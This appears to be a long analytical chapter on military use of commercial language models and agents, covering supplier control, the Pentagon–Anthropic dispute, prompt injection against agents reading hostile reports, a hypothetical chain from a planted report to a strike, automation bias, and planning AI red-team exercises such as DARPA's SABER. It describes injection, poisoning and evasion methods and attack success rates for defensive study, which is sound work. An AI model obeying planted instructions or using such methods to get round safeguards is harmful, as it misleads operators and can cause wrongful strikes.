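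Millions of users will quickly find a commercial model's ordinary faults, so wide use tests for these better than any military programme could. Supporters also treat wide use as the better test overall, but it will probably not reveal backdoors, because their designers choose triggers that ordinary users are unlikely to type. It also will not show how a model handles intercepted messages in a language few civilian users speak.

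It seems reasonable to demand traceability for the drone's detector, which is small and learns mostly from images that the developers can account for. A commercial model is probably the only realistic choice for the tool that summarises 300 reports a day. Because that model can't be traced, it is better to limit the harm it can do. For example, staff could send reports from the most reliable sources straight to the commander as well as through the tool.

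### What the supplier controls

Supporters of commercial models also say that customers can quickly replace a model when a better or safer one appears. Whether they can depends partly on how much control the supplier keeps after the sale. That control also affects how dependable the model is, even when the supplier is honest.

If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can update it without the customer installing anything. The new version may be better on average but worse at the customer's task, and the customer's old test results no longer describe it. A contract can require notice and a fixed version, or the customer can keep a copy on its own computers. The copy won't change unexpectedly, but it also won't improve or have newly discovered flaws fixed until the customer installs a new version.

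Suppliers also limit what customers may do with a model, through contract terms and by training the model to refuse some requests. A refusal in the middle of an operation is a failure for the user, whatever the reason. Refusals are easier to test for than backdoors because the supplier usually publishes the limits and testers can try tasks close to them.

Finally, the service can end because the supplier goes bankrupt, withdraws a model or falls out with the customer, or because the customer leaves.

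### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. In a court filing reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

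Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military must make operational decisions, but said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and did not interfere with those decisions.

The Pentagon held that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, nor autonomous weapons that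 operate without human involvement. These statements suggest that the two sides disagreed less about what the military planned to do than about who should set the limits.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out its products. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts under separate procurement-security laws, and the courts reached different results.

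In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models already deployed in national security systems, and that its technology was "no riskier" than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

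On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant to the legal definition.

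The two courts' technical points are compatible, because a company with no access to an installed copy can still change the next version. A customer can guard against that by testing each new version and keeping the old one until the new one passes. The customer cannot make a supplier build a version without restrictions, so a customer who can't accept the restrictions has to find another source.

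Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling does not cover the rest of the government. In December, unwire.hk reported that Anthropic had made a newer cyber security model available to vetted US public-sector teams on a government cloud.

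### How long a replacement takes

The Pentagon's phase-out of Anthropic's products shows how long it can take a large customer to replace a commercial model. The Pentagon confirmed on 5 October that it had stopped using them, 220 days after the order and more than a month after its own deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, took the delay as a sign that such models are "not just plug and play", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

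Accounts conflict over whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters in September that all work on the Maven Smart System had moved to other models months earlier, and that users liked the newer ChatGPT much better. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several sources described it as embedded in Maven. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which operates Maven, said the change had not disrupted operations. Michael and Sankar both have an interest in a smooth transition, and neither gave error rates from before and after the switch, which would be better evidence.

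Seven months is probably fast compared with building a new military model, so the reply to Khlaaf and colleagues has some merit, but it is very slow for a tool that a headquarters uses every day. The Pentagon also set its own timetable and could keep using Claude in the meantime, whereas a supplier that cut off its service might give a few weeks' notice or none.

Michael sensibly concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. The Pentagon now uses several models, which protects it if one is withdrawn, provided that staff have already tested the replacement on their own work. Having several gives less protection against usage limits, since OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now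 Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Several suppliers may not protect against poisoning either, because companies that train on the same public web pages may collect the same poisoned documents.

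## Using language models and agents on hostile input

An opponent can exploit a language model that nobody has poisoned, because in military use the model reads text that the opponent wrote. The risk has grown over the past year because US forces and NATO now use language models for work ranging from travel forms to target lists.

### What is in use in late 2026

The Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 experiment in searching drone footage. It combines reports and ranks targets, and now also suggests ways to strike them, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). A language model lets staff question the system in ordinary sentences. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) puts the number of users in September at more than 100,000. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones.

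As US forces prepared to attack Iran, Maven and Claude proposed and ranked hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates, according to a Washington Post report cited in *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026). The forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. In a sworn statement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total after 96 hours at 2,000, according to *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 13,000 targets in one month. These figures average about 340 and 430 a day, both within an outside estimate of 300 to 500.

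All these figures measure pace, not how many targets staff identified correctly. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. It is also unclear which model did the reading. Stanley credited a government version of xAI's Grok, while press reports in March named Claude. Maven may have used both, and Stanley, who was defending xAI's data centre in a lawsuit, had a reason to stress Grok. This matters because a test of one model's resistance to hostile text is weak evidence of another's.

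GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026, and all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The portal already supported more than 100,000 custom agents by July, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. In September, it had more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

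Agent Network is much less advanced. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that it is meant to be used first for military decision-making and predictive targeting. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that commanders should get options within seconds while people keep authority over targets. Agent Network is one of a group of priority projects that were due to hold initial demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and said nothing about the projects' status.

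NATO moved from plans to trials within a year. tportal's *NATO simulirao kako bi izgledao digitalni kolaps Europe* reports that in December 2025 NATO was developing a chatbot to advise commanders during cyber incidents but had not used it even in exercises. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents in an exercise in November 2026. OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. That is more than 100,000 tokens a second, far more than people could type or read, so software must supply or produce most of them. In cyber defence, some of that material, such as suspicious files and emails, comes from the intruder.

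### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

A model that summarises reports receives the developer's standing instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and the documents $d$ as one long sequence of tokens. It then produces its output $y$ one token at a time from a probability distribution that depends on the whole sequence:

$$y \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s, u, d\,)$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the model's learned settings. Developers mark where each part of the sequence begins and train the model to give priority to $s$ and $u$, but this produces only a strong tendency. Nothing in the calculation prevents words in $d$ from working as instructions. Ordinary language models lack a protection available in older software such as databases, where a programmer can send the command and the data separately so that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever it contains.

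Developers can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because some are legitimate. Suppose a patrol writes, "Disregard this morning's report, the coordinates were wrong." A model summarizing the patrol's messages has to act on that sentence. But an opponent who has taken over the patrol's radio can send the same words about a report that was right. The model can't handle both messages correctly without information about who sent each one, which the text alone doesn't provide.

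An opponent can influence all the usual kinds of report. The opponent writes the intercepted messages and may know that someone is listening. Anyone can write a public post. A partner may have copied the same post or believed the same informant, so its reports are not necessarily safer.

### False reports and injected instructions

The false correction from the captured radio is a false report, although it is worded as an instruction, because it would mislead a careful human analyst too. In a prompt injection, the model would follow a sentence that the analyst would notice as odd and ignore. A team that is unsure which attack it is looking at can give the text to an analyst who has no AI tool and check whether it misleads them.

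A newer model may resist injected instructions more often, but that gives no protection against a plausible lie. A supplier's figures on prompt injection therefore cover only part of the threat, and it may be the smaller part for a headquarters that already receives many deliberate falsehoods. Injection is easier to discover than a good false report that looks like any other, because the injected text stays in the original report, where anyone who opens it can find it.

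### How often agents obey

Two public competitions give the largest counts of successful attacks on agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. The paper also gives success rates of 27.1% for indirect injection and 5.7% for direct attacks. Both are higher than the overall rate, so the paper must calculate them on some other basis. The ratio between them is more informative than either figure, because it suggests that agents are much easier to mislead through the content they read than through instructions from their users.

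The second competition covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring until the opponent tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

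$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, the opponent has an even chance of succeeding at least once after eight attempts; at 0.5%, it takes 139. That reduction is worthwhile, but sending 139 messages still takes little effort.

Attacks could succeed more or less often against a military tool than they did in the competitions. They might succeed less often because participants could see whether an attempt had worked and improve it, whereas an opponent who plants a report rarely sees the summary. But the competition totals also include many clumsy first tries, and an opponent can practise on the same commercial product and send only the best result. Practising on a different model may be less useful, since 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, all failed on the closed models. Neither competition used military reports, and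 the models named here date from 2025. The results are still good evidence that some attacks would succeed, which is enough to rule out any design that depends on the model never obeying a planted instruction.

### From a planted report to a strike

In a hypothetical case, the staff tool that condenses 300 reports a day can also edit a target list. An opponent wants the army to hit a warehouse where families are sheltering, because the deaths would turn the town against the army. The opponent uses an informant's account to report a rocket launcher inside. The model includes the launcher in the commander's summary, the agent adds the warehouse to the target list, and an officer with 60 entries to review approves it.

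| Step | What goes wrong | Safeguard | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The page presents the launcher as a fact | Source label: ordinary software, not the model, prints "one informant, unconfirmed" beside the sentence | A lie from an informant with a good rating |
| Target list | The agent enters the warehouse as "confirmed" | Limited tool permissions: the agent can propose an entry but cannot confirm it | A false entry in the proper form |
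| Search for support | A partner's report repeats the same tip | Independent confirmation: a drone looks at the warehouse | A decoy launcher in the yard |
| Human approval | The officer has one minute and sees only the summary | The original reports, and time to read them | A well-written lie |
| Order to strike | Nobody looks at the warehouse again | Separate check before action: a second team compares the original reports, new images and the list of protected sites | Families who arrive after the last image |

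Now suppose that the source label fails to stop the planted report 60% of the time, independent confirmation 20%, the officer 70% and the separate check 30%. If these failures are independent, the report leads to a strike with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \approx 2.5\%$$

This calculation leaves out limited permissions because they can't stop a plain false report. They matter when the report also contains an injected instruction to mark the warehouse as confirmed. Without limited permissions, the agent obeys the instruction, nobody sends the drone, and the probability rises to 12.6%. With them, the probability stays at 2.5%, the same as for a false report with no injected instruction.

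The assumption of independence easily fails. If the second team reads the same summary as the officer instead of the original reports, it will tend to repeat the officer's mistake. In the worst case it catches nothing that the officer missed, and the probability of a strike rises from 2.5% to 8.4%. The opponent can also plant more than one report, and forty reports at 2.5% each give a 64% chance of at least one strike, unless the first few failures lead staff to distrust the informant.

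### Limiting what an agent may do

The US Army's Project Griffin, a pilot for agents that defend its networks, is an example of the controls a buyer can ask for. The Army wants a complete audit trail, confidence thresholds that administrators can adjust, a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, and a way to undo what an agent has done (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*). Wayne Sok, an Army product manager, warned that having many vulnerable agents would leave the Army exposed if opponents attacked them. The Army plans to use many agents, since its cyber command has "mapped out" an entire protection team made of them (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

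An undo function suits network defence, where staff can restore an account that an agent has blocked by mistake. A missile strike cannot be undone, so an agent that edits a target list needs tighter limits from the start. Confidence thresholds may protect less than they appear to, because text that misleads an agent can also make it more confident. If agents automatically cut off any computer that seems infected, an opponent can also get a healthy one cut off by making it seem infected.

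Developers can also divide the work between two models. The first reads the reports but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with the place, time, type of equipment and source number. The second has the tools but receives only the form. An injected sentence does not fit into a field that accepts only coordinates, so it never reaches the model that could act on it. False coordinates can still get through, and the form loses useful details, such as an informant's remark that he saw the launcher only from a distance. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a target list, as long as the officer can still open the original report.

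Checking permissions one agent at a time will not work on a platform like GenAI.mil. At ten minutes each, reviewing 100,000 agents would take one person about eight years of full-time work. An agent's default permissions therefore matter more than any later review.

### Over-reliance under time pressure

The assumption that the officer misses 70% of planted reports may be realistic, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Researchers call this automation bias. Kane and Chaudhry argue that language models make it worse because they present their recommendations articulately, with precise coordinates and a ranking, so nothing looks like a guess.

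Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, using simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one picture again without its mark, decided whether it showed an enemy or civilians, and chose whether to strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and the share of correct decisions fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were not military staff, and the task relied on memory of a brief image, so trained officers with documents in front of them may well do better. The result still casts doubt on the remedy of asking officers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because these participants had already made their decisions before the robot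 responded.

The pace of strikes in Iran suggests similar pressure but doesn't prove it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But 20 officers working around the clock could spend 29 minutes on each target, and planners had proposed hundreds of the targets before the war. The number of reviewers would be better evidence than the number of strikes. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

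People can also trust a system too little. In an earlier DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter jets, one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Training that only raises trust would solve this problem but worsen the problem of too much trust. The useful measure is how often staff reject bad recommendations compared with good ones.

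### What the DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has compared staff with and without AI in two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, in July 2025, software chose weapons for given targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds.

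Accounts of the quality of these plans differ. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Major General Robert Claude, who helped run the series, said not all of its plans were viable, and gave The War Zone the example of one that assigned an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. Such errors take time to find. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan (an invented figure), checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three.

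The third sprint, in September 2025, set harder problems that involved several services. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the plans from the best of several tools were viable, compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, cautioned that the organisers gave participants problems outside their normal training and deliberately put them under stress. The tools' developers had also reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the narratives in the briefing pack beforehand. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

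Henley reports that participants' trust in AI rose steadily during the sprint. Growing trust is reasonable when the tool is good, but it doesn't show that participants could spot the tool's mistakes. An officer who approved every plan from the best tool would be right 97% of the time and would catch none of the bad plans.

Later trials have produced fewer figures. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force combined tools from the first three sprints in May 2026, and that Ohlund reported faster decisions while analysis was still under way. Executive Gov reports that the July 2026 sprint collected data on operators' workload, but gives no results for speed or accuracy.

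None of these accounts describes an active opponent who tried to deceive the tools or tamper with their input. The July sprint came closest, because its tools were supposed to assess an opponent's counter-moves, according to G2Xchange's summary of the solicitation, but that does not mean anyone played the opponent. In the third sprint, people and software received the same briefing pack of about 20 pages, with no deceptive content. The organisers could easily add an opponent by having a red team alter a few of those pages, then counting how many plans were still viable and how many of the bad ones the officers rejected.

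## Planning and running a red-team exercise

Testing a whole drone or headquarters tool against an opponent takes more planning than altering a few pages of a briefing pack. The organisers choose a mission question, set the rules, decide what the red team may know and record a baseline. The red team then attacks, the developers fix what they can, the red team attacks again, and both sides report. DARPA's SABER programme is the main public attempt to work out how to do this for battlefield AI.

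### What SABER set out to test

DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had shown many such attacks, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats those results as an upper bound and leaves open whether an opponent could reach it in the field.

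This premise covers only attacks that exploit the way machine learning works. Marines evaded a DARPA detector without one, by hiding in a cardboard box. An army that had successfully used such an attack would also have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public demonstrations is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for bidders, the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), hypothesises that a red team with specialist tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. The four groups of tools are physical methods such as printed patterns, attacks calculated against the AI model, network intrusion, and electronic warfare. He adds that nobody had yet combined all four. Combining them matters because one method can supply what another lacks. For example, a printed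 pattern works better if an intruder has first copied the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian criticises earlier work for concentrating too much on the model and neglecting the sensors, data links and training pipeline around it.

SABER has four stages over 24 months:

| Months | Stage | Red team's aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation | None yet |
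| 5–13 | Exercise with an autonomous ground vehicle | Lower its average speed on the way to a goal |
| 14–22 | Exercise with an autonomous rotary-wing drone | Lower its success rate on missions such as reconnaissance or strikes |
| 23–24 | Wrap-up | None, as the teams document their methods and lessons |

Each exercise contains four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The two systems pose different problems. A ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths, so the team knows where to place a pattern, but the team may have to mislead cameras, thermal sensors, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The drone can arrive from any direction but probably carries only a camera and perhaps a thermal sensor.

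In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), one bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, the agency's off-road driving programme, and DARPA did not correct this. If the bidder was right, jamming satellite navigation may achieve little, because RACER vehicles can drive without GPS, according to Daigle's *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (2026).

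No results from either exercise appear to be public as of December 2026. DARPA planned to start in November 2025, but BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin did not receive their contracts until February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract and said its field tests were still to come. If the 24 months began in February, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027. The results may stay secret even then, because much of the work is classified and DARPA must approve anything the contractors publish.

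### The mission question and the rules

A red-team exercise is more useful if it tests whether an opponent with a set budget can affect the mission, not just whether the team can fool the detector. With enough time, the team can nearly always fool it. Based on the drone's threat model, the test could be whether an opponent who spends $20,000 per mission (an invented budget) can move twenty vehicles through the valley so that headquarters follows up fewer than five. SABER takes the same approach. An attack fails if its pattern confuses the ground vehicle's camera but the vehicle still reaches its goal just as quickly.

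Cyber red teams agree rules of engagement with the host, the organisation that owns the system, before they start. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, these rules define the scope and the threat model, forbid certain actions, protect people who act in good faith from legal trouble, and set deadlines for disclosing flaws. The host also states what evidence it wants, such as a report or a demonstration.

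For the drone, the rules might allow the red team to use smoke, decoys and paint inside the test range, to jam one frequency band there, and to try to break into a copy of the contractor's network. They might forbid bribery, any contact with the contractor's real network, and jamming while a rescue helicopter is in the air. They should also name someone on each side who can stop the exercise at any moment.

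The scope of an exercise limits what it can prove. In SABER, the red team may break into a system to steal the model or corrupt its sensor data, but not to take over the steering directly. DARPA is also not interested in cyber attacks on the defenders' command posts. These limits suit research into AI's weaknesses, but a team that had to ignore the easiest route cannot tell a commander how safe the vehicle is. A buyer should allow any method the opponent could use and note afterwards which ones worked through the AI.

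### What the team may know

SABER's red team starts without passwords, planted backdoors or a copy of the model. In its answers to bidders, DARPA added that it would vary the team's access from full knowledge down to a "hidden box", which presumably means the team can't even query the system. Comparing results across these levels shows how much of the system's protection depends on secrecy. Organisers should run the least informed attacks first or use separate teams, because people can't forget a model they have studied.

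The organisers also need a plan in case the red team gets stuck. If it spends the week failing to enter the contractor's network, nobody learns what an opponent could do with a stolen model. The organisers could hand over a copy of the model after two days and record that they did so. Poisoning raises a similar problem. A bidder asked whether the owners of the SABER systems would definitely retrain on data the red team had poisoned. DARPA gave no guarantee but said that it would test poisoned data pipelines. It is useful to run one test of whether poisoned data gets through and another of its effects once it has.

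If the crew has heard that decoys are coming, they will look for them, which also affects the result. At least some of the drone's missions should therefore take place without warning.

### Recording a baseline

An exercise needs a baseline without any attack, on the same ground and in the same weather, because a vehicle may slow down for mud. SABER adds another, the damage that a team can do with existing tools, which it measures in the first month of each exercise. DARPA then scores the red team with the formula

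$$R = \frac{1}{w_P P + w_T T + w_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower $P$ means more damage. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights $w_P$, $w_T$ and $w_C$ add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the setting. DARPA expects $R$ to exceed the baseline by 10% in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

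Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and that the first attack leaves the ground vehicle with 80% of its speed at half the maximum time and cost (all figures invented). Then

$$R = \frac{1}{0.6\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.5 + 0.2\times0.5} \approx 1.47$$

The team can reach the 40% target by slowing the vehicle to 48% of its speed with time and cost unchanged, or to 64% with both halved. DARPA wants the formula to show such trade-offs. But a commander needs to see the three numbers separately, because whether a convoy arrives by dawn depends on its speed, not on the red team's expenses.

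A rise in $R$ would also be weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because the team would probably do better by the ninth month even with its old tools. It will be meeting the same kind of vehicle for the fourth time, and DARPA expects it to learn from each experiment. Running a second team through all four experiments with only existing tools would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice. If that costs too much, newcomers with existing tools could take over some of the runs in the last experiment.

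### Attack, repair, attack again

Cyber red teams usually try the easy attacks first, because real opponents do. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI teams do the same. For the drone, that means trying smoke, jamming and decoys before anyone develops an optimised pattern. The team should mix attacked and ordinary runs in random order so that a change in the light isn't mistaken for a successful attack. It should also record failed attacks so that the developers know what the exercise covered.

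The developers then repair what they can. Under SABER, DARPA will share feedback with the systems' owners, but making the systems more robust is not part of the programme. That is reasonable when the aim is to build a better red team, but a buyer who stops there is left with known problems that have not been fixed. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call an exercise performative if nobody ranks the findings, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

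The second attack has to include methods designed with knowledge of the repair. If headquarters has responded to cold decoys by favouring vehicles that both of the drone's sensors detected, repeating the cold decoys will make the repair look perfect. Only heated decoys and covered vehicles will show how easily an opponent can defeat it. The team should also repeat the runs without any attack to find out whether the repair has made ordinary missions worse.

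Some flaws can't be repaired. Sinha and colleagues write that researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered to mislead a model, for more than a decade with little progress on robustness. They compare such flaws to Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors that engineers have no general way to remove. Companies block the known ways of exploiting Spectre and add further layers of protection, which makes attacks harder. The limits on what the staff tool may do with a target list are one such layer. To test them, the red team should count how many false targets reach the list as confirmed in the second attack, because the model may still obey planted instructions almost as often as before.

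The report should give each attack's effect on the mission, its cost, the access it needed and the conditions in which it worked. It also has to reach everyone who uses the same component. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness. Military secrecy makes this more likely, because two programmes that use the same base model may not know of each other. The rules of engagement should therefore specify who will warn other users.

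### A branch of cyber security or something wider

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should be a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, drawing on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported planning the engagement with the host, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities. Each group was therefore testing only part of the system, while an opponent will attack whichever part is weakest.

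Their other argument is that cyber security already has rules of engagement, threat models, disclosure procedures and well-maintained tools, and extending these should be cheaper than inventing new ones. Cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. Bastian's slides describe a similar gap inside the Pentagon. Its cyber testing has six phases, from understanding the requirements to a full adversarial assessment, but its AI security testing had only rough versions of the first three. It also had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no test ground for them.

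Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers don't distinguish between AI problems and software problems. They are responding to the view that AI differs so much from ordinary software that cyber security habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Supporters of this view want separate disclosure centres and reward schemes for people who find flaws in AI.

Majumdar and colleagues also want AI teams to learn from cyber security, but they think both fields have made red-teaming too narrow. They trace it to the war games that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, and regard it as a way of questioning a plan before anyone carries it out. Their version covers seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it asks whether users will rely on the system too much or find ways around it. Majumdar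 and colleagues doubt whether cyber methods will transfer fully, because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend on the people around them.

The disagreement is largely about what counts as a failure. A cyber team says the system has failed when an opponent reaches a goal, while Majumdar and colleagues also count any case where it works against its users' interests, even if no opponent is present. In testing the drone, a cyber team would look for a route to the model file. A wider team might notice that headquarters can follow up only ten detections per mission, so a second aircraft to check detections could help more than a better detector.

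The cyber approach seems better for running an exercise, because it provides limits, duties and an end point. An exercise that covered all seven stages and the incentives of everyone involved might never finish. The wider approach is more useful earlier, when the organisers choose the mission question. Neither paper tests its proposal, so there is no evidence yet that merged or wider teams find more serious flaws. SABER could provide some evidence, but only about tools and only for some kinds of AI, not including language models.

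### Experts, crowds and automated tests

The choice of people matters as much as the framework. The three main types of red team find different things:

| Type | Finds well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Small expert team | Attacks with several steps, such as an intrusion followed by a pattern | Flaws outside its members' experience, and rare failures that need thousands of attempts |
| Crowdsourced exercise | Unusual inputs, and errors that only people from a particular profession would notice | Attacks that need secret information, special equipment or weeks of preparation |
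| Automated testing | Known attacks, repeated in thousands of variations after every change | New kinds of attack, and problems that arise over a long period of use |

In a pilot for the Pentagon's AI office, clinicians and health analysts tested language models for summarising medical notes and answering medical questions. A security specialist could get such a model to break its rules, but a clinician is more likely to notice that a summary has left out a drug allergy. Intelligence analysts could check the tool that summarises reports for similar errors. A crowd can also make a very large number of attempts, as the public competitions on attacking agents showed.

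Crowds are much less suitable for the drone. When a bidder asked about using a distributed team for SABER, DARPA replied that the on-site work would make this "tough", and everyone at the experiments needs a security clearance. A public exercise with a similar commercial drone would avoid the secrecy problem but would show opponents which attacks work.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that much of what people call red-teaming is testing that software could do, but they warn against relying on automated tests that send a model one message and check one answer. Such a test would never reveal that a user trusts the report summariser a little more each week until he stops opening the original reports.

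Bastian's long-term aim is an AI agent that studies a system and recommends which attacks to try. On networks, GPT-6.2 Astra already goes further, as AISI's simulated intrusion showed. AI can therefore take over some of the experts' work on networks, but physical tests still need people to park the vehicles and light the smoke. It makes sense to run automated tests first, so that experts don't spend expensive time finding flaws that software could have found.

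### Isolating the test

A red team uses real attacks, so the organisers have to prevent those attacks from affecting anyone outside the exercise. Jamming can reach aircraft several kilometres outside the test range, so the team needs an agreed frequency band, a power limit and someone monitoring the signal at the boundary. Poisoned images may end up in the training data for the next version of the real detector unless the team works on a separate copy of the data and deletes it afterwards. For intrusions, the organisers build a copy of the network with false passwords and no connection to the original. Drones that normally carry weapons should fly without live ones.

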